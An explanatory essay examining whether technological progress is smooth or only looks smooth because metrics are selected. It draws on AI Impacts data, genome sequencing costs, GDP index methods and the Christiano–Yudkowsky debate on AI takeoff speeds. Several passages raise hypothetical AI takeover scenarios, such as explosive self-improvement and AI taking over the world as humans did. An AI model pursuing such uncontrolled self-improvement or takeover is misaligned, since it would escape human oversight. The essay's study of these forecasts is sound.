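# Is technological progress smooth, or are the smooth metrics selected?

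## What does it mean for technological progress to be smooth?

Technological progress is improvement over time in what tools, machines and processes can do, or in what they cost. Engineers, economists and forecasters track it by plotting some measured quantity over time, and many of the best-known plots are very regular. Gradualists think this regularity is normal and that it is sensible to expect it from the next technology by default. Their critics raise a selection objection, which is that the smooth examples come from industries, metrics or scales that somebody picked, knowingly or not, because they are smooth. The dispute was sharpest in arguments about AI, including a 2021 debate between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about the debate, reports Yudkowsky's objection that progress may look gradual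 only in retrospect, once people know which metric to graph. But the question applies to technology in general, and most of the historical evidence concerns things like ships, engines and explosives.

### Reading a progress graph

A metric is a quantity used to track a technology over time, such as top speed or cost per watt. Each technology has many. AI Impacts is a research group that studies past technologies for clues about the future of AI. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight metrics for the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton. They range from cotton ginned per minute in perfect laboratory conditions to the number of injuries among workers. A new gin could double the laboratory figure without changing the number of injuries.

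A trend is the line or curve that an analyst fits to a metric's past values and extends forward. Most analysts use one of two shapes. A linear trend adds the same amount every year, and an exponential trend multiplies by the same factor every year. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, write the exponential as

Q(t) = Q₀ · e^(k(t − t₀))

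where Q(t) is performance at time t, Q₀ is performance at the starting date t₀, and k is the rate of improvement. They define long-term improvement by record-breaking points only, meaning the best performance that any firm or product has reached so far. That convention already removes some roughness. If one company's product stops improving while a rival's carries on, the record line keeps rising and the stall leaves no trace.

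The scale of the vertical axis also affects how a graph looks. Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear axis and equal ratios on a logarithmic one, where the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. A metric that grows 7% a year rises about 870-fold in a century. On a logarithmic axis this growth is a straight line, but on a linear axis it stays near the bottom for decades and makes half of its total climb in the last ten years or so, which looks like a sudden surge.

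Progress is smooth when new values stay close to the trend set by earlier values, however steep that trend is. A metric that doubles every year for twenty years is perfectly smooth, though it ends about a million times higher than it began. One that stays flat for fifty years and then gains 30% in a week is slow but not smooth. Writers on AI have often confused smooth with slow, because "slow takeoff" became a common name for a smooth rise in AI abilities. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that a smooth takeoff could well be the faster one in calendar time, since AI at each stage would help to build the next.

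Smoothness in this sense also differs from mathematical continuity. A staircase with regular steps is discontinuous, but anyone who has seen a few steps can extend it. People who have seen only the early part of an S-shaped curve are notoriously bad at guessing where it will bend, even though the curve is continuous. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* uses similar examples to argue that the real disagreement is about whether the future will resemble the past, which is also what matters to a forecaster.

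### Measuring a jump

A discontinuity is a single step well above the earlier trend. AI Impacts measures its size as the number of years the step would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. In its worked example, a metric that had been rising linearly by two units a year went from 600 to 800 units in five years. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once, this method counts no discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least 100.

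For an exponential trend the calculation needs logarithms. Let P be the value that the trend predicted for today, N the value that actually appeared, and g the yearly growth rate. Left to itself, the trend would have needed s more years to reach N, where P(1 + g)^s = N. Solving for s gives the size of the jump:

s = ln(N / P) / ln(1 + g)

P already includes the growth that was due since the last data point, so there is nothing further to subtract.

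Suppose an invention doubles a metric relative to its trend. If the metric had been growing 7% a year, the jump is ln 2 / ln 1.07, or about 10 years of progress at the earlier rate. If it had been growing 1% a year, the same doubling is a jump of about 70 years. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) gives a rate of 7.12% a year for piston engines between 1896 and 1971, measured in watts per dollar, so an engine that suddenly delivered twice the expected power for the money would have been about ten years early. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) gives measured rates from 3.1% to 65% a year across technologies. A doubling is a jump of about 23 years at the slowest of those rates and about 1.4 years at the fastest.

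| Yearly growth before the jump | Size of a doubling above trend | Gain above trend needed for a 10-year jump | Gain above trend needed for a 100-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 1.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 3.1% | 23 years | 1.4 times | 21 times |
| 7% | 10 years | 2 times | 870 times |
| 25% | 3 years | 9 times | 5 billion times |
| 65% | 1.4 years | 150 times | over 10²¹ times |

The same physical gain can therefore count as a small or large jump, depending on how fast the metric was improving beforehand. In a slow field, a 10% improvement can count as a ten-year jump. In a field that grows 25% a year, a hundred-year jump would take a five-billion-fold gain, so a search for hundred-year jumps will find almost none there, even if progress felt abrupt to people working in the field. Measuring jumps in years is a good way to tell how early a development arrived, but a poor way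 to tell how much changed at once.

Any such number also depends on two further judgements. The first is whether the jump stands out from the noise. If the earlier points scatter widely, a new point far from the fitted line is not very surprising, and AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" only when a researcher judges it to be a clear departure from a well-formed trend. The second is whether the data show a jump or a change in the rate of progress, which depends heavily on how the data points are spaced.

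The same progress can look like a spell of faster growth in quarterly data and a discontinuity in sparser data, as the cost of sequencing a human genome shows. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked this cost since 2001, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio reproduce the figures in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. Between September 2001 and October 2007 the cost fell from $95.3 million to $7.1 million, so the amount of sequencing a dollar could buy grew about 53% a year. After the sequencing centres moved to a new generation of machines, the cost fell to $3.1 million by January 2008 and $7,743 by October 2011. The first quarter after the change put progress less than two years further ahead of the 2001–2007 trend, and no other quarter up to October 2011 had a larger jump. An analyst who had only the October 2007 and October 2011 figures would calculate a single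 jump of 12 years. NHGRI itself describes the break in January 2008 as a "sudden and profound" outpacing of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power that it uses as a yardstick.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about smoothness often fail to separate a claim about technology, that most metrics people care about improve smoothly, from a claim about evidence, that the smooth graphs we see are a biased sample. Both could be true, though people tend to treat them as opposites.

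If 800 of 1,000 metrics improve smoothly, an advocate who picks out twenty smooth graphs is showing a biased sample, even though smooth progress is the norm. The advocate could show the same twenty graphs if only 300 of the metrics were smooth. A random sample of twenty would distinguish the two cases, because it would contain about sixteen smooth graphs in the first and about six in the second.

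A critic who proves that somebody picked the graphs removes a piece of evidence for smooth progress but supplies no evidence for jumps. A gradualist gains little by answering with more graphs picked in the same way. Selection can also favor jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found ten events that each put some metric clearly more than a century ahead of its trend. Because the search targeted technologies likely to contain jumps, the report treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

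### Where selection can enter

Selection can begin with the choice of industry, because an analyst can fit a trend only where people have measured the same thing for a long time. Singh and colleagues count reliable measurements for just over 30 fields of technology, which together account for less than 15% of US patents. They write that such measurements have rarely if ever been made in software and clinical medicine. A long, consistent series is easiest to keep when a product stays the same kind of thing for decades, and it would be unsurprising if those products also improved more evenly than the rest, though the unmeasured fields may be just as smooth. To fill the gap, Singh and colleagues estimate improvement rates for 1,757 fields from patterns of citation between patents. Because they calibrated the estimates on 30 measured technologies and assumed a constant rate in each field, the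 results are evidence of how fast technologies improve but cannot show whether they improve smoothly.

Within an industry, the size of a jump also depends on the metric. The cost of sequencing a raw megabase (a million letters of DNA) fell from $397 to $15 between October 2007 and April 2008, which was about seven years of progress at the earlier rate. Over the same six months, the cost per genome got only about three and a half years ahead of its trend. The new machines read DNA in shorter pieces, so NHGRI raised the number of times they had to cover each stretch of the genome from six to thirty before it counted the genome as done. The choice of metric matters far more for nuclear weapons. They were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend for earlier explosives in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts could not establish that they were any advance in cost-effectiveness. Its evidence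 on cost is weak.

The choice of scale covers both the axis and the shape of the fitted curve. NHGRI's graph of cost per genome has a logarithmic axis that runs from $100 to $100 million, so a sudden halving of the cost takes up only 5% of its height. Changing the fitted curve can remove a jump entirely. AI Impacts examined the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 and found eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years against linear or exponential trends. It found none against a hyperbola, a curve that grows ever faster and reaches infinity at a finite date. The same change of curve reduces the jump for the *Great Eastern*, an enormous British steamship of 1858, from about 400 years to 11 or 13. The hyperbola fits the warship data, but it is an odd choice for the expected course of shipbuilding because it predicts infinitely large ships.

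The last choice is the time window, which includes both where the graph stops and where the trend starts. From 1841 to 1909, passenger liners held the records for crossing the Atlantic, and AI Impacts found only one jump of ten years or more in that period, by the steamship *Oregon* in 1884. A graph that ended in 1909 would make progress look smooth. In 1919, two British aviators flew a converted bomber across without stopping, at an average of 106 knots, and put the record 351 years ahead of its trend. The starting point matters for land speed records. Measured against one straight line through the whole history, they contain no jump of more than ten years. If the analyst starts a new line each time the pace changes, the same records contain four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

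## Who says smooth progress is the rule, and who says the examples are selected?

The argument took shape in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on a blog. Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the Industrial Revolution. People would improve many technologies over decades, each building on earlier ones, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, with no single moment when the revolution happened. Yudkowsky thought the step from human-like to vastly superhuman AI could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years. Hanson also expected the first human-like AIs to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning advanced much faster than brain uploading, which made his version of the argument less relevant, and Christiano became the main defender of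 gradualism.

### The case from slightly worse versions

Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that would change the world almost as much. Little of this argument is specific to AI. A poor version of a valuable thing is usually easier to build than a good one, and it is usually still worth something, so a technology should rarely go from no effect to an enormous effect in one step.

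The essay's forecast, quoted in the transcript of Yudkowsky and Christiano's debate (2021), is that world output will double over some four-year period before it doubles in any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3–4% Christiano gave as the current rate, so even his gradual path is very steep. He was not certain of it, and according to Alexander he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

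Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest historical counterexample to smooth progress, and thought that physics gave good reasons for them to be one. He also limited his argument to qualities that somebody is trying to improve. Humans can do science and their close relatives, chimpanzees, cannot, which looks like a huge jump in ability. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science. He wrote that in human technology too, "features of the technology that aren't being optimized change rapidly all the time".

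He argued in online discussion after the 2021 debate that many people work on a goal when it is obviously valuable, and that in fields with a lot of spending and impact most progress is gradual "for most ways of measuring". He applied this to solar panels, fusion reactors, rockets and semiconductors as much as to AI. He also argued that if abrupt progress were common, it should show up in the base rate, meaning how often jumps occur in a defined set of cases over a defined period.

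The phrase about ways of measuring is an answer to the charge of cherry-picking. If most metrics are smooth, an advocate's choice of metric matters little, because a critic who picked another before seeing the data would usually get a smooth line too.

This makes the thesis testable in principle, but only with an agreed list of metrics, which nobody has. An analyst could raise the smooth share by counting cost per pound, cost per bale and cost per working day as three metrics of the cotton gin, without learning anything new about gins. Christiano's wording also varies. Later in the discussion, which Christiano, Ngo and colleagues published as a transcript, he says that most technologies improve quite gradually "on metrics that people care about or track". This claim is narrower, and more plausible given his exception for features nobody is optimizing. It is also more open to the selection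 objection, since people track only some metrics.

### The charge that smooth industries became the default

Most of Yudkowsky and Christiano is Yudkowsky's reply to *Takeoff Speeds*. He accepts that a slightly worse version of a technology nearly always exists first, in some sense, but denies that we can infer much about its effects from this. He writes that an almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. He couldn't think of a company before Amazon that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

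The pile is an example of a threshold effect, in which a gradually changing input passes a critical level and the outcome changes greatly. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others, and the multiplication factor is the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. Yudkowsky compares factors of 0.999 and 1.001, which differ by only 0.2%. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction at 0.999 has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its starting level, while a reaction at 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold.

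Christiano told Yudkowsky that he had no strong view on whether a breakthrough's predecessors contain 90% of its technology, which is the version of his argument that these examples are used against. His claim was about what earlier systems could do. If some AI could improve itself explosively in a day, he argued, there would have been one years before that could do it in a month. The Wright Flyer example bears directly on that claim because it concerns how well earlier machines flew, but the Amazon example does not because it counts ideas.

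Yudkowsky's selection objection concerns industries. He thought the essay relied on an unstated picture of highly competitive manufacturing, in which many firms make small innovations that together improve benchmark results by perhaps 10% a year. Progress in such industries is smooth, and he suspected that readers were using them, without saying so, as the model for technology in general. The essay explained away cases that did not fit, such as humans and chimpanzees, one at a time. It never had to justify the manufacturing comparison in the same way, because it never named those industries. He asked what readers would make of an essay that instead took fast takeoff as the default and showed, argument by argument, that the case for slow takeoff might fail.

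In a follow-up the next day, he wrote more carefully that steady improvement of this kind is "narrowly precedented for particular industries with high competition and steady benchmark progress". He allowed that it has happened and that the path to advanced AI might resemble it, but he did not accept it as the default for major events in the history of technology. Even in chipmaking, his model case, he noted that TSMC, the leading manufacturer, had an advantage its rivals lacked, as Intel had before it.

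Yudkowsky is right that the essay gave readers no sample to inspect. Alexander, who was more sympathetic to Christiano, also says Christiano gave no specifics on individual technologies, and points to collections of graphs by the blog Nintil and by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. But "narrowly precedented" is also a claim about frequency, and Yudkowsky did not count industries either.

Alexander's example of smoothness is a graph of British economic output in which the Industrial Revolution appears as part of a regular exponential curve. A gradualist can take this as evidence that even the most famous upheaval in economic history was gradual. A critic can answer that a measure on which the Industrial Revolution hardly shows is a poor guide to upheavals. Yudkowsky held a version of the critic's view about the future, expecting world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. If so,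 a smooth graph of output would be no evidence against a catastrophe.

### What would go on the Y-axis?

Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky agreed that one can measure how fast AI researchers improve their systems. Yudkowsky said no and asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" He said he had a rough feeling that AI had moved faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but could not say what had moved faster. Christiano made three suggestions.

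One metric was the computing power needed for a fixed task. Researchers can often do a task first with a lot of computation and later with less, so an analyst can track how quickly the requirement falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting to know but not obviously relevant to anything important. The metric also works only for tasks that some system can already do.

Christiano also proposed holding resources fixed and tracking the quality of the output, or the revenue it brings in. An advantage of revenue is that people pay for what they find useful. Yudkowsky objected elsewhere in the debate that competition can keep a company's earnings far below the value it creates, and that regulation can keep a useful product off the market for years. Revenue might therefore stay smooth even when usefulness jumps, and a change in the law could make it jump without any change in the technology.

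For the board game Go, Christiano suggested Elo, a rating system that infers strength from the results of games. If two players have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

Players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of about 174 points raises that to 73%, and a lead of 347 points raises it to 88%. Christiano would have plotted Elo against either time or research spending. The choice matters a good deal because AlphaGo, the program with which the AI company DeepMind beat leading professionals, came from a much larger effort than earlier Go programs. Yudkowsky pointed out that if somebody suddenly spent far more, progress could look sharp when plotted against time even if it was smooth relative to spending. A forecaster who wants a warning cares about the graph against time, and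 would have to predict spending as well to get one from the smooth graph.

Yudkowsky also wondered whether Elo still measures the same thing when a few programs far above human level play only one another, and Christiano agreed that the rating is extremely problematic in that case. Christiano suggested that the underlying difficulty might be combining many tasks into one measure that people care about, and Yudkowsky partly agreed.

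The 2026 essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* takes the sceptical side further. Judging whether progress is smooth requires a scale on which every unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius stands for the same amount of extra heat. The essay argues that AI has no such scale. A higher benchmark score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but it does not show by how much, and the next ten points could represent a tiny or an enormous gain in ability. Elo has real units, but they measure winning. The best chess programs would never lose to a human however many games they played, yet few people would conclude that they are infinitely better at chess.

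If that is correct, it undermines confident claims about jumps in AI as much as those about smoothness. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is less critical of measures that estimate a real-world quantity directly, such as the profits an AI agent makes or how much faster people work with AI help. These are close to revenue, the measure Christiano suggested. The problem is also milder for most older technologies. A ship that goes from 10 to 20 knots has doubled its speed under any reasonable definition, though it may still be unclear whether speed was the quality that mattered.

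Alexander uses an imaginary case to show why the choice of scale seemed so important to Yudkowsky. Suppose an AI's "effective IQ" starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but people can observe it only vaguely. Somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate never changed, so a historian who later found the right metric could draw a smooth curve through both years.

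In comments that Alexander reproduces, Yudkowsky called this sort of reasoning a shell game in which someone finds a smooth trend line beneath the abilities that people notice, which do "weird jumpy things", and then tells the audience to expect smooth changes in those abilities. Christiano thought the complaint was bogus. He was willing to make gradualist predictions about the money people pay for AI, the jobs it does or its results on any current benchmark, and he could propose other measures if Yudkowsky disliked those. This offer answers the charge that gradualists choose their metrics afterwards, provided that the critic can name a measurable quantity in advance. Yudkowsky, however, doubted that anyone knew how to measure the things he was worried about.

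### Both sides pick examples

A list of abrupt inventions can be as selective as a list of smooth graphs. Books and films dwell on the moment when something flew or exploded, and few histories cover small improvements, such as a 4% improvement in a pump. Yudkowsky said the technological history he knew was usually about somebody who departed from the popular direction, but added that this might be "a selective focus of history on the more interesting cases". Similarly, Christiano would be surprised if research projects regularly produced far more value than they cost, but not by a tenfold return "in a given case that was selected for working well".

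According to Alexander, Christiano's favourite comparisons were the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, chess programs, inventions such as computers and ships, and world output. Yudkowsky preferred the examples below. Christiano answered most of them in Yudkowsky and Christiano or the discussions around it.

| Yudkowsky's example | Why it looks abrupt | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and chimpanzees | A modest change in the brain led to science and spaceflight | Evolution was not selecting for those abilities |
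| Nuclear weapons | No earlier bomb did anything comparable | A real exception, with good physical reasons behind it |
| The Wright Flyer | Earlier prototypes were not slower aircraft | It had to get much better before it was important |
| Bitcoin | No forerunner a year earlier had a tenth of its transactions | It was small even beside the AI industry of 2021 |
| AlphaGo | It broke the trend in Go-playing ability | A large laboratory replaced individual programmers, and the jump was only a few years |
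| AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | It far exceeded what specialists expected | Its value was probably small |

Each answer is reasonable on its own, but together they let a gradualist set a case aside because nobody was optimizing for the result, the field was small, the value was low, or the physics was special. Critics can fairly ask for the rules for excluding cases before they offer another example. How a field is defined can also determine whether a case counts. Few people were building heavier-than-air machines when the Wrights succeeded, but Yudkowsky noted that spending on travelling machines of every kind was large. Christiano's thesis about well-funded fields therefore covers the Flyer if the field is transport, but not if it is powered flight.

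Yudkowsky supported this objection with an example from outside technology. He had heard that Apple co-founder Steve Jobs searched for a successor 90% as good as himself and failed to find one despite having almost unlimited money. Yudkowsky argued that if the best AI project must have close rivals, the best chief executive should too, since there are billions of humans and they are built very much alike. Christiano and colleagues record his suspicion that gradualism amounts to a rule that "the coin always comes up heads on Heady occasions", where an obscure intuition determines which occasions are Heady.

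Christiano saw no inconsistency. He expected technological progress to be like past technological progress and elections to be like past elections, which doesn't imply that talented people are closely matched. He asked in return what method Yudkowsky used to predict progress in batteries, solar panels, robots and microscopes. These improve unremarkably year after year, and anyone who didn't expect that would be wrong nearly all the time.

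This is a strong argument about what to predict for next year, but a weaker one about where progress comes from. If a metric grows 1% a year for 99 years and triples in the hundredth, a forecaster who always predicts an ordinary year is right 99 times out of 100. But the ordinary years together multiply the metric by about 2.7, less than the exceptional year does. People who count years and people who count total improvement can therefore disagree about whether the technology progressed smoothly.

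Alexander borrows the phrase "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side answers the other's comparison with a different one. A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. One side says AI is an economic transition, and those are slow. The other says it is a weapon like the nuclear bomb, which was sudden. In Alexander's parody, one player adds that AI will be slow because it has a hard case like a turtle, and the other replies that it will be fast because it is dangerous like a tiger. He complains that with so many comparisons available, people can get whatever result they want. He thought both men tried to avoid the game but neither entirely managed it. Yudkowsky had concluded as early as 2013 that the analogies contradicted one another and that forecasters should reason about how AI itself works, but he kept returning to the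 chimpanzee comparison.

### Can other technologies tell us anything about a new one?

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that knowing how often technologies jump would be of much use, even if the figure came from an unbiased list. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, an earlier transcript in the series, he said he was confused about the role that "innovations are almost always low-impact" plays in the gradualist case. He did not see how the modest effects of other inventions could bear on whether an efficient algorithm for human-level scientific reasoning exists, which is a fact about the physical world.

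In Christiano and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah considered what would follow if, in a great many fields, new discoveries very rarely had an immediate large impact. One could conclude that every field is different, so the pattern in one is no evidence about another, or that some unknown common cause makes sudden impact rare. Shah thought it reasonable to suppose that such a cause exists and to expect it to keep operating until there is evidence against it. Bensinger accepted the form of the argument but thought it carried little weight.

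In his test case, an alien arrives in 1800 and announces that new physics will one day allow bombs that destroy at least a city. The question is how likely the first such bomb is to also set fire to the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth. Bensinger thought the history of boat and building sizes was almost irrelevant, because the bomb's power would depend on physics that nobody in 1800 had studied. If one past technology in 20 had shown a comparable jump, Shah would start at about 5%, then treat the news that the physics was entirely new as a reason to move well away from that figure.

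Bensinger compared worrying about the base rate for all technologies to standing in a bookshop and fearing that it won't have a particular book because most shops sell no books. Shah's example was a randomly generated claim that a woman named Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing about Alice should give this less than a 10% chance. The chance goes up a little if she loves Halloween and a lot if she runs a haunted house every year, and a visit to her home could settle the matter.

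The two comparisons are compatible, since both start from a general rate and then change it in the light of specific facts. In odds form, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A starting chance of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, so evidence has to favour a jump by 19 to 1 to bring the chance up to 50%. Knowing that a shop is a bookshop easily does that. Knowing that Alice likes Halloween does not.

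Bensinger and Shah disagreed about which kind of evidence they had about AI. Bensinger thought that AI that could do science across many fields would be like a new human, and humans had already taken over the world once. Shah saw no sign that human-level AI would differ in kind from a larger version of existing AI, just as the first bridge over ten metres did not differ in kind from shorter ones. He therefore stayed near his starting figure, but said he would change his mind if AI turned out to involve something comparable to entirely new physics.

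Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, thought Bensinger was underrating history. Even if physics and intelligence have nothing in common, he argued, past cases show how often people make great leaps of insight and how much they tend to overestimate the difference between a new technology and an old one. Bensinger replied that neither fact would have helped anyone in 1800 estimate the force of a nuclear explosion. That seems right, but his reply is less convincing on whether a small group could build the bomb without anyone noticing the steps on the way, which depends on human effort as much as on physics.

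The selection objection also applies to Shah's starting figure. His one in 20 was only an illustration, but any real figure would come from a list of technologies that somebody chose. If that person had favoured smooth cases and the true rate were five in 20, the starting odds of a jump would be 1 to 3. Evidence that favoured a jump by only 3 to 1 would bring the chance of one to 50%, and evidence of 19 to 1 would bring it to about 86%.

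## Can the choice of metric make any progress look smooth?

Any figure for how often technologies jump depends on the metric as well as the list of technologies. For almost any technology that keeps improving, an analyst who wants a smooth graph can get one by stretching the scale, including the technology in a large total, or keeping the metric's name while changing the quantity it refers to. People do all of these in respectable work, mostly for good reasons and without meaning to mislead.

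### Stretching the scale

Take a metric that rises every year, and call its value in year t f(t). Since no value comes up twice, each one belongs to a single year, and the inverse function f⁻¹ turns the value back into that year. An analyst who plots f⁻¹ of the metric instead of the metric itself gets

f⁻¹(f(t)) = t

which is a straight line however f behaved. The table does this for the top speed of an imaginary vehicle.

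| Year | Top speed (km/h) | Gain on the year before (km/h) | Grade on the new scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 23 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 140 | 117 | 4 |
| 5 | 142 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 145 | 3 | 6 |

The vehicle becomes six times as fast in year 4, yet it climbs exactly one grade each year. A higher grade always means a faster vehicle, but going from grade 1 to grade 2 adds 1 km/h, while going from grade 3 to grade 4 adds 117 km/h.

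The straight line contains no information about the vehicle, because the analyst chose six grades to fit six speeds and could have fitted any other six rising speeds equally well. It also can't be used to forecast speed, because the vehicle will reach grade 7 in year 7 but nobody can say what speed that is until then. The scale doesn't work for anything else either. A rival vehicle that started at 20 km/h and gained a steady 25 km/h a year would stay between grades 3 and 4 from year 2 to year 5 and then jump to grade 6.

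A logarithmic axis also stretches the scale, but it does so in the same way for every technology, and nobody adjusts it to fit a particular one. The risk is greatest when an analyst tries several reasonable-looking scales and curves and keeps the one that fits best. One such change, the use of a hyperbola, removed eleven jumps from the history of British warships.

The same problem affects the imaginary AI in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, whose "effective IQ" triples every year but which transforms society only as it nears 200. The constant tripling is a discovery about AI if the IQ figures came from a test that had nothing to do with the AI's effects on society. But if people worked the figures out backwards from those effects, stretching the scale until every year counted the same, they have only repeated the trick with the vehicle.

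Even a sound IQ scale would give less warning than its smoothness suggests. An AI that triples its score every year gets from 15 to 200 in under two and a half years. People could use the curve as a warning only if they already knew that society changes near 200 and not near 2,000, which takes another two years to reach. The curve doesn't show where that change happens. Some scoring rules have the opposite effect and make gradual gains look like jumps.

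### Adding many goods together

Gradualists often point to gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all final goods and services an economy produces in a year. "Real" GDP is meant to remove changes in prices and leave only changes in quantities. But statisticians can add a tonne of wheat to a computer only by giving each a price, and the total depends on which year's prices they use.

Measured economic growth can depend enormously on which year's prices are used. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that the US economy grew in 1998 by 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Computing power was so expensive in 1970 that, at 1970 prices, the extra computers of 1998 added a huge amount to measured output.

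The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which produces the official figures, gave up fixed prices for this reason in 1996. It now works out each year's growth from the prices of that year and the year before, and links the yearly results in a chain. If L is the factor by which output grew at last year's prices and P the factor at this year's prices, the official growth factor is √(L × P). A simpler formula, the Törnqvist index, gives nearly the same answer when changes from year to year are modest:

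ln(growth factor of the total) = s₁ ln q₁ + s₂ ln q₂ + …

Here q is the factor by which the quantity of one good has grown, and s is that good's share of total spending, averaged over the two years.

Suppose people always spend 1% of their money on some good, and over a decade its quantity rises tenfold while the quantities of all other goods stay the same. Real GDP grows by a factor of 10^0.01, or about 2.3%. A thousandfold rise would add about 7%. If the whole tenfold rise came in a single year, the official formula would give 4.9%, because it averages a 9% rise at the old prices with a 0.9% rise at the new ones. In an economy where everything had been growing 3% a year, that year's rise would equal about 78 years of normal growth for the good and a little over a year and a half for GDP.

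Computers are a real example. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, they contributed only 0.16 percentage points to average US growth of 2.78% a year between 1973 and 1995, a period that included the arrival of the personal computer. In the boom of 1995–99, they contributed 0.37 points of the 4.15% average annual growth.

The choice of index can also change the shape of the curve. The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002) describes an economy that makes only computers and oranges, whose people spend half their income on each. Every year it produces 10% more computers and the same number of oranges. A chain index of output grows by about 5% a year indefinitely. Measured at first-year prices, output also grows by 5% at first, but its growth rate reaches 8.7% after twenty years and keeps climbing towards 10%. The same output therefore shows steady growth on one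 index and accelerating growth on the other.

The British series that Alexander used to illustrate smooth progress is also a total. Machines transformed cotton spinning within a few decades, but most people went on spending most of their money on food, housing and other things that changed slowly. British output would probably have looked smooth whether spinning improved steadily or in leaps. The graph is therefore poor evidence about how any one invention arrived, although it is good evidence that no invention suddenly made the whole country richer. It also covers a fairly short period. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that simply extrapolating the very long-run trend in world output would imply massive increases in the growth rate, although growth in the last half-century has fallen well behind that pattern.

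John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, takes the argument further in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021). He imagines an economy that produces three units of apples and three of brass, all at $1 each. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people use 15 units of it. At the old prices, output has tripled, from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it has risen only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. Goods that improve a lot get little weight at the new prices because they have become cheap, so Wentworth concludes that real GDP mainly tracks the goods that technology has revolutionized least. He thinks GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, and that its past smoothness is therefore almost no evidence about whether AI will jump.

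Wentworth's explanation fits an index with fixed recent prices better than it fits a chain index. A chain index values transistors made in 1970 at 1970 prices, however cheap they later became, so they add little to the total only because people spent little on them. For his apples and brass example, the official formula gives a doubling, which is about midway between his two answers in percentage terms. He knew that the official US figures use chaining, tried it, and thought the conclusion was much the same for long-term growth. He seems to be right on the narrower point about evidence, since the dilution in the 1% example doesn't depend on whether the prices are old or new.

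One reader who replied to Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* defended the way real GDP weights goods. Nobody can buy wine made in 2058 until that year, when its price will drop from infinity to something ordinary, but nobody would call that a revolution. Real GDP ignores such changes because it weights each good by how much buyers value a little more of it. Wentworth accepted the mathematics but replied that a measure of value to consumers isn't necessarily the right one for forecasting AI.

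Another reader imagined a pill that gives everyone 30 more years of healthy life. GDP gets a large boost if the pill starts out expensive and slowly becomes cheaper. If it is very cheap from the start, it adds almost nothing to GDP and might even reduce it by putting much of the healthcare industry out of work. This is a more serious problem than dilution, because GDP records an invention that arrives gradually but misses the same invention if it arrives suddenly.

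### The price of light

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, tested the official statistics on a single service, light, because people want much the same thing from a fire, a candle and a bulb, and because physicists can measure it. Tim Harford describes the experiments in the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. Nordhaus burned 9 kg of wood, then sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measured the glow of each with a light meter. Sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood would have produced as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. By the early 1990s, sixty hours of paid work bought 52 years of such light.

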